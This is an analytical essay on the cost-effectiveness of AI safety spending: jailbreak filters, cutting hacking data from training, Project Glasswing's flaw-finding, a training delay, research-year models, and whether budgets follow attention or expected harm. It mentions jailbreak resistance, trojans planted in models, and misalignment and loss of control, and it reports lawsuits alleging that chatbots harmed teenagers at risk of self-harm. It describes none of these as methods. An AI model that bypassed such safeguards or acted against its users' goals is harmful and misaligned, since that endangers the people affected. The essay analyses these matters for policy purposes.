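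None of these tests measured how many attackers the filters stop, but we can calculate how many deaths the filters would have to prevent to be worth their cost. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing for its customers would have paid about $2.4 billion a year for the first version and would pay about $83 million for the latest. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the first version would have to avert 167 expected deaths a year, and the latest would have to avert six. The lowest estimate of the deaths that AI adds through biological attack was 1,200 a year, so one company's filters would have had to remove 14 percent of that risk in 2025 and would now have to remove half a percent. The latest version therefore looks worth buying even on pessimistic assumptions, unless attackers can switch to another company's unfiltered model.

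### Taking hacking out of the training data

Filters are little use on open-weight models, because anyone can download the model and run it without them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent.

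The model therefore solved 81 percent of tasks instead of 90.5 percent, which doubled its failure rate. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent. Moonshot thus removed about a sixth of the hacking ability that the new model would otherwise have gained, and released the model with the rest.

The effect on what attackers can do is probably smaller still. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Attackers can use that model instead, so the cuts kept the best score among free models at 85.7 percent rather than 90.5. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing knowledge back into the downloaded model.

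Moonshot hasn't published what the cuts cost. The model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so the loss of general skill may have been small, though defenders of computer systems lost a useful tool, as did attackers. The benefit has been measured only as a drop in a test score, from 90.5 to 81 percent. Nobody knows how many attacks that drop prevents, and the number could be close to zero if the tasks the model still solves are the ones criminals need.

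### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can also lower the risk of cyberattack by finding software flaws before criminals do. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026, giving companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

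By November 2, the project had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. According to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 1,654 of these entries were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. It had reported 4,866 to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, was preparing to report 193, and had marked only 217 as fixed.

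Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher number, 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources in *Glasswing* and explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The higher number is the better guide to harm because criminals can't use a flaw that has been repaired.

The two counts also suggest different rates of repair. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger in early September for the security firm VulnCheck. Two months later he found only 15 more and concluded that fixes had stalled. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported 97 patched flaws on the dashboard in May, and the dashboard's count has risen more than sixfold in the less than six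 months since. Over the same period, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 percent to 12 percent, leaving seven of every eight still open. These increases don't rule out a slowdown since September.

Dividing the $104 million by the number of repairs would give a misleading cost per repair. The promised credits also pay for companies such as Microsoft and Cisco to search their own software, and Anthropic's figures don't include those companies' repairs. In addition, the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, which is based on what customers pay.

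The best way to spend an additional dollar depends on whether the shortage is in finding flaws or in checking and repairing them. Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can repair 1,000 flaws a year and already have 5,000 reports waiting. Paying to find one more flaw prevents no harm that year unless it is worse than one of the 1,000 they would have repaired. Paying someone to check reports and write repairs fixes flaws that would otherwise have remained. Finding flaws was the better purchase when few people were looking for them, but the shortage now seems to be in checking and repair.

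Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) supports this. It reports that the company's staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it names human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the checking to people who are often unpaid. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of them: 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still waiting for a verdict.

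Anthropic reports a much better accuracy rate, 94.2 percent, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to repair. Cornelißen's own small scanning project confirms each flaw and supplies proof before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80 percent of its 120 findings. He has an interest in the comparison, and his method may not scale to thousands of reports, but the difference between fix rates of 80 percent and 12 percent is large.

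AI might do more of the repair work as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet concluded in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that this work still needs skilled engineers. They asked two models from mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, and the models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. But six hard cases are weak evidence about easier ones, and the two companies that made the models have since released stronger ones.

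There is almost no evidence about harm. VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have used. If attackers used these flaws at the average rate, the number would be about six. The low number could mean that the flaws weren't worth attacking, as VulnCheck suspects, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers could use them, as the project intends. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement for it, so it isn't a neutral judge between these explanations.

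### Six weeks of delay

Some people think the best safety measure is to build AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

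That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, and rival companies had no obligation to stop. These two facts probably account for much of the difference.

Anthropic hasn't said what the delay cost. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day. If the later launch reduced revenue by 1 percent for six weeks, it would cost about $38 million, or $13 million to $19 million for each day it postpones the danger. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher, or close to zero if customers keep using the older model.

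A delay is useful only if people use the time well. Suppose an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. At the same rate, two and a half days would reduce it by about 0.0034 percentage points, or 270,000 expected lives in a population of 8 billion. At a cost of $38 million, that is about $140 per life. But nobody has measured what a year of preparation achieves, and if companies spent the extra time on ordinary product work, the delay would have no benefit.

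The forecast also leaves out the benefit Amodei gave as his reason for the delay. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might make the next model harder to steal or better behaved, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The estimate of two to three days is therefore a poor measure of the delay's benefits, but it is a good reason not to assume that a pause at one company delays the whole field by the same amount.

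### Research measured in years

Grants for training and research affect harm less directly, since a student who takes a course this year may do useful work a decade from now, or never. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, commissioned models that compare such programmes without estimating their effect on risk. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY).

One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, at the peak of their productivity. The work has to be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. The models convert other kinds of work into this unit:

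QARYs per person = role × ability × sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI)

They make the calculation twice, with and without the programme, and count the difference as its benefit. For example, paying a very good scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, instead of on something irrelevant to safety gives:

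1 (scientist) × 10 (ability) × 10 (relevance) × 1 year = 100

Small reductions for productivity and for work done later in the year bring this down to 84. The cost is therefore about $6,000 per QARY, or 170 QARYs per million dollars.

The next table shows results for seven programmes at four stages of the calculation, in QARYs per million dollars. The first column of numbers accounts only for costs and participants. The second also weights people by the jobs they have or are likely to get. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. The third adds ability and the relevance of their research. The last adds productivity over a career, the chance of leaving the field, and a 20 percent annual discount, which makes a research year eight years from now count for about a sixth of one today.

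| Programme | Cost and participants | Jobs | Ability and relevance | Career and discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at an AI conference | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at the same conference | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect trojans | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| University student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
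| Online-era safety course for undergraduates | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

The social event cost $5,200 and is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the $9 million fellowship. The competition does worse relative to the other programmes in the second column because it attracted many engineers, while professors came to the social event and the workshop. In most cases, the last step reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of the student programmes more than that of the professional ones, because students do most of their research years later.

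The figure for the social event is hard to believe. In the model, an event that cost about $15 a head produced an average of nearly half a research year per attendee. A reader who went through the code found that this result depends on assuming the event made each attendee's later research about 25 percent more relevant to safety. He also found that the model seemed to use two different attendance numbers. A small shift in the work of hundreds of well-placed people can be worth more than one new researcher, but nobody compared the attendees' later research with that of similar people who stayed away.

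The event also can't use much money. It might be the best way to spend $5,200, but a funder with $5 million can't hold a thousand of them at one conference. CAIS recognised this and didn't recommend dropping lower-ranked programmes. Its estimate for the Atlas Fellowship is also unfair because the fellowship taught general reasoning, while the model counts only technical safety research. CAIS set that programme's inputs without the organisers, who were too busy to help.

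QARYs don't count work by politicians, lobbyists and officials, so they can't be used to compare a research grant with a campaign for a law. Most of the inputs were quick guesses by staff and people who ran the programmes. The most important guess is relevance, and CAIS thought that two reasonable views of it could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to reorder most of the table.

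*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well experts can judge relevance by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Using 92 pairs, it estimated that a human expert would agree with the other experts' choices 77 percent of the time. The best AI model agreed 60 percent of the time, which with so few pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure is well above chance, so a panel of experts should pick better projects than a lottery would. However, experts who share a mistaken view of what will matter would agree with one another and still be wrong, and no one yet knows which proposals would have reduced the danger. The QARY calculation also requires an estimate of whether one proposal is twice or a hundred times as good as another, which is much harder to judge than which of the two is better.

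### Preparing for a world without industry

A few analysts have tried to estimate how much harm each dollar prevents. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can, with preparing for the collapse of industry. A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack could cut off electricity over a large part of the world, and most farming depends on industry for fuel and fertiliser.

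The preparations would be cheap, costing roughly $30 million to $50 million in total. About $5 million would pay for ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80 percent of the world's people within a day's walk of a receiver. The rest would go on tested instructions for farming and making tools by hand, and on government plans for moving people to food and water.

They measured benefits as the share of humanity's long-term potential that a measure preserves. If extinction destroys all of that potential, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points preserves 0.01 percent. One of their two models uses inputs that Sandberg chose, and its average values give a simple version of the calculation:

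0.09% chance of collapse a year × 7% of potential lost × 3% of that loss prevented × 20 years = 0.0038% of humanity's potential

If the preparation costs $50 million, preserving 0.01 percent this way costs about $130 million. The full model runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, and 90 percent of the results fall between $12.5 million and $1 billion. The other model relies partly on a poll at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Respondents thought a collapse would do more lasting damage and that preparation would prevent much more of it, and the resulting range is about $33,000 to $250 million.

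The estimated cost of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percent through AGI safety research ranges from $20 million to $12.5 billion, assuming the world had already spent $3 billion on that research. People in the field sometimes quote these figures informally. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, the median benefit per dollar corresponds to a cost of about $500 million for each 0.01 percent cut, and the mean benefit per dollar to about $75 million.

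With Sandberg's inputs, preparing for the loss of industry has a 76 percent chance of being more cost-effective than AGI safety research, averaged over the whole $50 million, but its expected benefit per dollar is only a fifth as large. This is because preparation is moderately more cost-effective in most runs, while safety research is enormously more cost-effective in the rest. A funder would therefore pick preparation for the best odds of having chosen well, but safety research to avert the most expected harm.

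Denkenberger and colleagues put most weight on the value of the next dollar spent. At the time, the world had spent less than $100,000 directly on these preparations. They assumed logarithmic returns, which make a dollar's value inversely proportional to the total spent before it, so the 100,000th dollar is worth 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. The next dollar for preparation was then 20 times as cost-effective as the next dollar for AGI safety with Sandberg's inputs, and 5,000 times with the poll's. Both models gave about 99 percent confidence that preparation was the better use of that dollar. To reverse the result, they had to set four inputs to pessimistic values at once in one model and seven in the other.

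That confidence is too high. Logarithmic returns are a doubtful assumption this early in a field, as Cotton-Barratt himself warned. The first $100,000 spent on a radio network may also achieve nothing useful until there is enough money for stations and receivers. Denkenberger's organisation, ALLFED, works on this kind of preparation, and the poll respondents answered right after a presentation about it. The AGI model adapts earlier guesses and predates today's AI systems. These objections do much less to weaken the milder conclusion that spending a few million dollars on a neglected catastrophe could be as good a use of money as more AI safety research.

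The paper also converts its estimate for AGI safety into a cost of $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved among people alive today. Even the top of that range is far below what governments pay to save a life. But every step from a dollar of research to a smaller chance of catastrophe is a guess, so the low cost is a reason to examine those guesses more closely before spending the money.

### A trial league table

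The table below collects these results. Prices can be ranked only within a group, and the measures in the third group have no price per unit of benefit.

| Measure | Price | How far the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Per quality-adjusted research year** | | |
| Conference social event | $35 | Output, modelled |
| Conference workshop | $310 | Output, modelled |
| Trojan detection competition | $2,500 | Output, modelled |
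| Undergraduate stipends | $2,900 | Output, modelled |
| Strong scientist for one year | $6,000 | Output, modelled |
| University student group | $7,000 | Output, modelled |
| Undergraduate safety course | $52,000 | Output, modelled |
| Atlas Fellowship | $210,000 | Output, modelled |
| **Per 0.01% of humanity's potential** | | |
| Preparing for loss of industry, poll inputs | $33,000 to $250 million | Harm, modelled |
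| Preparing for loss of industry, Sandberg's inputs | $12.5 million to $1 billion | Harm, modelled |
| AGI safety research after $3 billion | $20 million to $12.5 billion | Harm, modelled |
| **Cannot be ranked** | | |
| Latest constitutional classifiers | About 0.8% extra computing | Resistance to jailbreaks, tested |
| Removing hacking material from training | Unknown | Hacking ability, tested |
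| Project Glasswing | $104 million promised | Repairs, partly counted |
| Six-week training delay | Unknown | Date of dangerous capabilities, modelled |

The measures with the best evidence are not ranked, because their test scores can't be converted into lives or research years. Anthropic and Moonshot tested what their safeguards do, but no one has done the same for the social event at the top of the ranking.

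The ranges in the second group overlap so much that their order means little. In the first group, the ninefold gap between the social event and the workshop is no larger than the gaps between different analysts' estimates for the same chemical regulation. The nearly 700-fold gap between the workshop and the Atlas Fellowship would normally be convincing, but a disagreement about relevance could explain it.

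Merging the first two groups would require an estimate of how much a research year lowers the risk. If 100,000 QARYs preserved 0.01 percent of humanity's potential, preserving that much would cost about $31 million through the workshop and about $21 billion through the Atlas Fellowship. The workshop would then be more cost-effective than most estimates for AGI safety research, and the fellowship less cost-effective than all of them. If it took ten million QARYs instead, the workshop's figure would rise to $3.1 billion, and it would look like a poor use of money. No study provides a basis for choosing between the two QARY figures.

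## Whether AI safety spending follows attention or expected harm

Nobody can yet rank most AI safety measures by the harm they avert, so funders must be choosing on some other basis, perhaps which dangers are in the news or frighten people most. Governments have done something similar with other dangers, where the evidence is much better than it is for AI.

### EPA checks its own priorities

In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, which compared the agency's priorities with the size of the risks it could work on. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, explains how his policy office ran the project. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months ranking 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. One group ranked them by cancer risk, and others by risk of other illness, damage to nature, and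 losses such as corroded materials and poor visibility. Nobody tried to combine the four rankings. The experts relied heavily on judgment because the data were worse than they had hoped.

EPA's effort did not match the risk rankings well. It put little effort into radon in homes, other indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming, which posed relatively high risks. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which posed medium or low risks. In national polls, chemical waste was among people's biggest environmental worries, while indoor air pollution and global warming came near the bottom. Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks.

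The match with public opinion has at least one big exception. People also worried a great deal about accidents at chemical plants, yet Morgenstern lists accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the high risks that EPA neglected. The law probably explains much of what public attention doesn't. EPA administered nine major statutes, and Congress increasingly told it what to do and by when. Congress didn't excuse missed deadlines, even when the agency was working on something more important. Public worry may well have shaped those statutes, which could then keep directing money long after the public's worries had changed.

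The experts ranked the risks that remained after existing controls. Industrial water pollution may have looked minor because EPA had spent so much on controlling it, and if so, cutting the budget would bring the danger back. Morgenstern didn't think past spending explained the results for waste sites, where risks looked low even without much past effort. The experts also did not consider how much it would cost to reduce each risk. Morgenstern strongly suspected that moving money to the neglected problems would do more good, but his office had not done the analysis. A mistake could be expensive, since EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) put public and private spending on environmental protection at about $100 billion a year.

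### Dread, and votes for disaster relief

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Two groups of ordinary people put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely matched how many deaths each hazard caused in a year. Other people's rankings depended more on dread, which was strongest for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those they harmed. Unfamiliarity also mattered, especially when a hazard was new or invisible. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how psychological and social reactions can cause a risk that experts consider minor to have large effects on society and the economy.

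These studies are about perception and don't show where money goes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether the president's party gained votes in US counties where the government had spent more on disasters. It used records from about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for national swings. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, brought no measurable gain.

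From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, with a margin of error from roughly $3 to $27. Even $3 would be an excellent return. The estimate is an average, though, and the next project might prevent less damage per dollar than the ones the government chose first.

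They also found a shift in spending that looks very much like a response to salience. Preparedness spending on natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Over the same period, grants to fire departments, mostly for terrorism, raised total preparedness spending to $3.55 per person. The September 11 attacks gave people good reason to think terrorism was more dangerous than they had believed, but no reason to think floods and hurricanes were less dangerous.

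Voters may prefer relief just because they like receiving money, a simpler explanation than attention. Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments won votes. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that voters valued preparedness more than legislators typically assumed. The government could therefore underfund preparedness even if voters would have supported it.

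### What salience would look like in AI

If attention drives AI safety spending, budgets should track news coverage or public concern more closely than they track the expected harm that money could prevent. Budgets should also jump after events that reveal little about the risk.

Spending more after an accident is sensible if the accident provides a lot of new information. Suppose a company thinks a certain kind of accident is equally likely to happen about once a year or about once a decade. If one happens in the first year, the company should raise its probability for the higher rate from 50 to 87 percent. Its expected number of accidents per year then rises from 0.55 to 0.88, which would easily justify a budget increase of around 60 percent, but a tenfold increase would need some other explanation. A road safety agency learns almost nothing from one more fatal crash because it already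 expects tens of thousands. Slovic made a similar point about nuclear accidents, arguing that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

There are only five broad groups of threats, so it is hard to tell from their budgets whether spending follows attention or expected harm. Two unrelated rankings of five items will agree perfectly, or differ only by swapping two neighbours, about one time in 24. Even a complete set of budgets would therefore be weak evidence unless its ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by attention or by expected harm. Finer categories and data on changes over time help.

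### What large companies disclose

The most detailed risk categories come from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. It judged the severity of each risk using 272 experts' ratings from an earlier survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

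Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the severe risks than the milder ones. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's goals. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, which experts put among the five most severe risks. Even among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

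A company can acknowledge a risk while spending almost nothing on it, so acknowledgment is a poor measure of spending. Seventy-one of the 100 companies reported some protective measure, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, probably two of the biggest spenders on preventing loss of control, because neither was publicly listed when Saeri and colleagues chose the companies.

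Attention may not explain what companies disclose any better than severity does. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a danger that got plenty of attention but little safety work. Journalists and academics had written a lot about people becoming dependent on chatbots or losing the ability to think for themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that the documents rarely covered these problems. At the leading AI conferences in 2025, 10 of about 18,000 papers did. Keyword counts are no better than corporate reports as a measure of spending, but if safety work followed the news, there should have been more than ten papers on these problems.

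Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on dangers that the law covers or that put customers off, and on problems that are easy to detect and quick to improve. They also think that academics copy the industry's priorities. They admit that this list is based heavily on their own perception, but the legal and commercial motives fit the corporate documents well. The five risks that the largest companies acknowledged most often were discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and damage to human creative work. All of these can lead to lawsuits, fines or direct losses for the company, whereas if AI concentrates power, most of the harm falls on other people.

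Saeri and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. For large companies in general, exposure to a risk therefore explains disclosure better than expected harm or news coverage does. It is much less certain whether exposure also explains what AI developers spend.

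### After the lawsuits over young users

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The company announced new protections for minors that month, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it over his death.

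The timing suggests that the companies were reacting to publicity, but they may also have learned something. They probably learned little about the danger, because they already had the conversations. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. The lawsuits raised the potential cost of ignoring the danger, and California added legal duties when it passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Bad publicity, legal risk and the new law came within a few months of each other, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much each mattered. The measures were also fairly easy to introduce, since parental controls are ordinary software.

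Liability can make a company pay for harm that it would otherwise ignore. However, lawsuits are a poor measure of harm, and a company can't tell from them whether its product is too cautious or not cautious enough. If chatbots raised their users' suicide risk by even 1 percent, a company that considered only the lawsuits would count about a hundredth of the deaths this caused in one year. But if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, the same company might make its product too cautious and leave some people without help.

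### The response to AI-found software flaws

Anthropic's spending on Project Glasswing in 2026 looks less like a reaction to news. The company started the project after its Mythos model proved unusually good at finding software flaws. That result and the British institute's test on a simulated company network were strong evidence that the danger had grown, and much of the news coverage came after Anthropic's own announcement.

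The way Anthropic divided the money gives more reason to suspect that spending followed attention. It promised 25 times as much in credits for using its model as in donations for open-source security, and the project has found flaws far faster than maintainers have repaired them. Finding thousands of flaws attracts more attention than helping a volunteer repair one, much as voters notice disaster relief payments more than flood protection.

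The split has explanations other than salience. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and introduce more organisations to its product. The company may also not have known in April that checking and repair would become the bottleneck. Now that it knows, where it puts the next $100 million will be better evidence. If most of that money also goes to finding flaws, ignorance will no longer be a good explanation, and publicity and profit will look more likely.

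### The UK institute drops "Safety"

Governments have less reason than companies to worry about lawsuits and more to worry about votes and allies. In February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

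Journalists disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, which had included social harms. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the institute had aimed to tackle weapons and loss of control from the start. Kyle said in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the name matched what the team had always done and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. Some people were not satisfied, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported their objections.

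Politics seems a better explanation for the new name than public fear or new estimates of harm. Kyle announced it three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Four months after Kyle's announcement, the United States dropped "Safety" from the name of its institute. Kyle didn't justify the change with evidence that weapons had become more dangerous or bias less so.

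It is much less clear that spending shifted. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, which probably moved some staff to work on crime. But in July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on preventing loss of control, a risk that Kyle's examples left out and the institute's name doesn't suggest.

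### Money, harm and attention compared

News coverage is the easiest kind of attention to measure. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted worldwide news coverage of AI risks by type. Existential risks made up 7.24 percent of the coverage, content safety 8.29 percent and risks to people's thinking 14.2 percent. Environmental risks made up less than 2 percent, which leaves about 68 percent for societal and legal risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that malicious use was the second most common risk category in the news but the third in academic papers.

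The table below compares attention with spending and expected harm. The categories match only roughly. For example, the news studies and the corporate survey don't separate biological attacks from cyberattacks. The death equivalents for cyberattacks are based on the US Department of Transportation's value of a life.

| Threat | Money | Expected harm a year | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm to users | Moderation and legal compliance, amount unknown | Unknown | Societal and legal risks fill about two thirds of coverage |
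| Cyberattack | High on British and American government lists | $6–136 billion, or about 400 to 10,000 deaths | Malicious use ranks second in the news; 35 of the 100 largest companies acknowledge weapons and cyberattacks |
| Biological attack | High on British and American government lists | 1,200 to 136,000 deaths | Included with cyberattack |
| Loss of control | Most foundation money for technical research | 400,000 to 4 million deaths | Existential risks get 7% of coverage; 2 of the 100 companies acknowledge misalignment |
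| Concentration of power | Not a headline priority for the British, American or EU bodies | No estimate | None of the 100 companies acknowledges it |

The foundations that pay for technical research spend most of that money on the threat with the highest estimates of harm, even though it gets a small share of news coverage.

The governments' priorities fit several explanations. Malicious use gets a lot of coverage, but biological attacks and cyberattacks could also do great harm, and protecting people from attack is one of a government's basic jobs. The data can't show which of these reasons decided the budgets. AI companies spend the most, but nobody has published a breakdown of their spending by threat, so it isn't possible to test whether that spending follows attention or expected harm.

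Expert estimates collected by Saeri and colleagues count against the idea that governments put misuse first because it is easier to prevent. The survey asked for the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first with no new protective measures and then with practical, cost-effective ones. The chance fell from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, from about 17 to 9 percent for misalignment and from 18 to 11 percent for concentration of power. These are all drops of roughly 40 to 50 percent, so the experts apparently didn't think misalignment was much harder to reduce than weapons and cyberattacks. But the drops are so similar that the experts may just have reduced every risk by a standard fraction, and the survey didn't specify what the measures would cost.

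Similar probabilities in the survey also don't imply similar expected harm, because it defines a catastrophe loosely, as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a million deaths is equivalent to about $14 trillion, or 140 times the financial threshold. The experts who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent probability may have had a very expensive series of hacks in mind, while those who rated misalignment may have been thinking of mass death.

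The most striking gap in the table is for concentration of power, which experts think is severe but governments and large companies rarely name as a priority. The survey defines it broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18 percent is not the chance of a coup. Even so, the gap is a good reason to ask what a first few million dollars could achieve. Morgenstern made the same argument about problems the EPA had neglected.

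### Dread and fairness as good reasons

Spending that departs from expected deaths isn't always a mistake. EPA's experts deliberately left out whether people chose a risk and whether it fell on them fairly, and both matter to many people. Someone who lives next to a leaking waste site usually didn't put the waste there, whereas a homeowner can test for radon and decide what to do about it. An adult who asks a chatbot for medical advice has taken some of the risk willingly. The victim of an engineered pathogen had no say, and a 14-year-old using a chatbot may not understand the risk well enough to accept it.

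A funder can check whether dread and fairness justify a budget by working out how much extra weight it gives to some deaths. If a government pays $30 million to prevent an expected death from biological attack and turns down a measure that would prevent a death from bad medical advice for $10 million, it is giving the first death at least three times the weight. Many voters might accept that, but they would probably not accept a weight of a thousand, and differences of that size appear in league tables of safety regulation. Dread and fairness can therefore justify moderate departures from the cheapest way to save lives, but they shouldn't be used to excuse every departure.

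### Whether catastrophe itself gets too much attention

Some people think salience has instead pushed too much effort towards catastrophe. Loss of control closely fits Slovic's description of a dreaded risk, since it is new, hard to observe and potentially fatal to everyone. If dread inflates people's estimates of the danger, donors will neglect people whom AI is already harming. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a field that defines safety as preventing catastrophes will probably prevent less harm than one that considers every kind of harm. It also concedes that if work on catastrophes prevents the most harm, the broader field will prioritize it too. The disagreement is then more about the size of the danger and how much spending can reduce it than about what safety means.

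*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows why it is hard to tell whether spending is based on fear or expected harm. The writer funds only projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that doesn't share their goals. The writer argues that such a system would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe and is the likely result of current methods. The grants are based on this estimate of harm, but if fear has made the estimated probability too high, they are still based on fear, and there is no record of past cases to check the probability against.

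Existential risks get about half as much space in the news as risks to people's thinking, and large companies hardly acknowledge them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies mostly put off dealing with catastrophic risks, and proposes that governments make them buy insurance against them. These points count against the claim that the press and most companies are obsessed with catastrophe. Both news studies are from 2025, though, and coverage may have changed as AI has become more capable.

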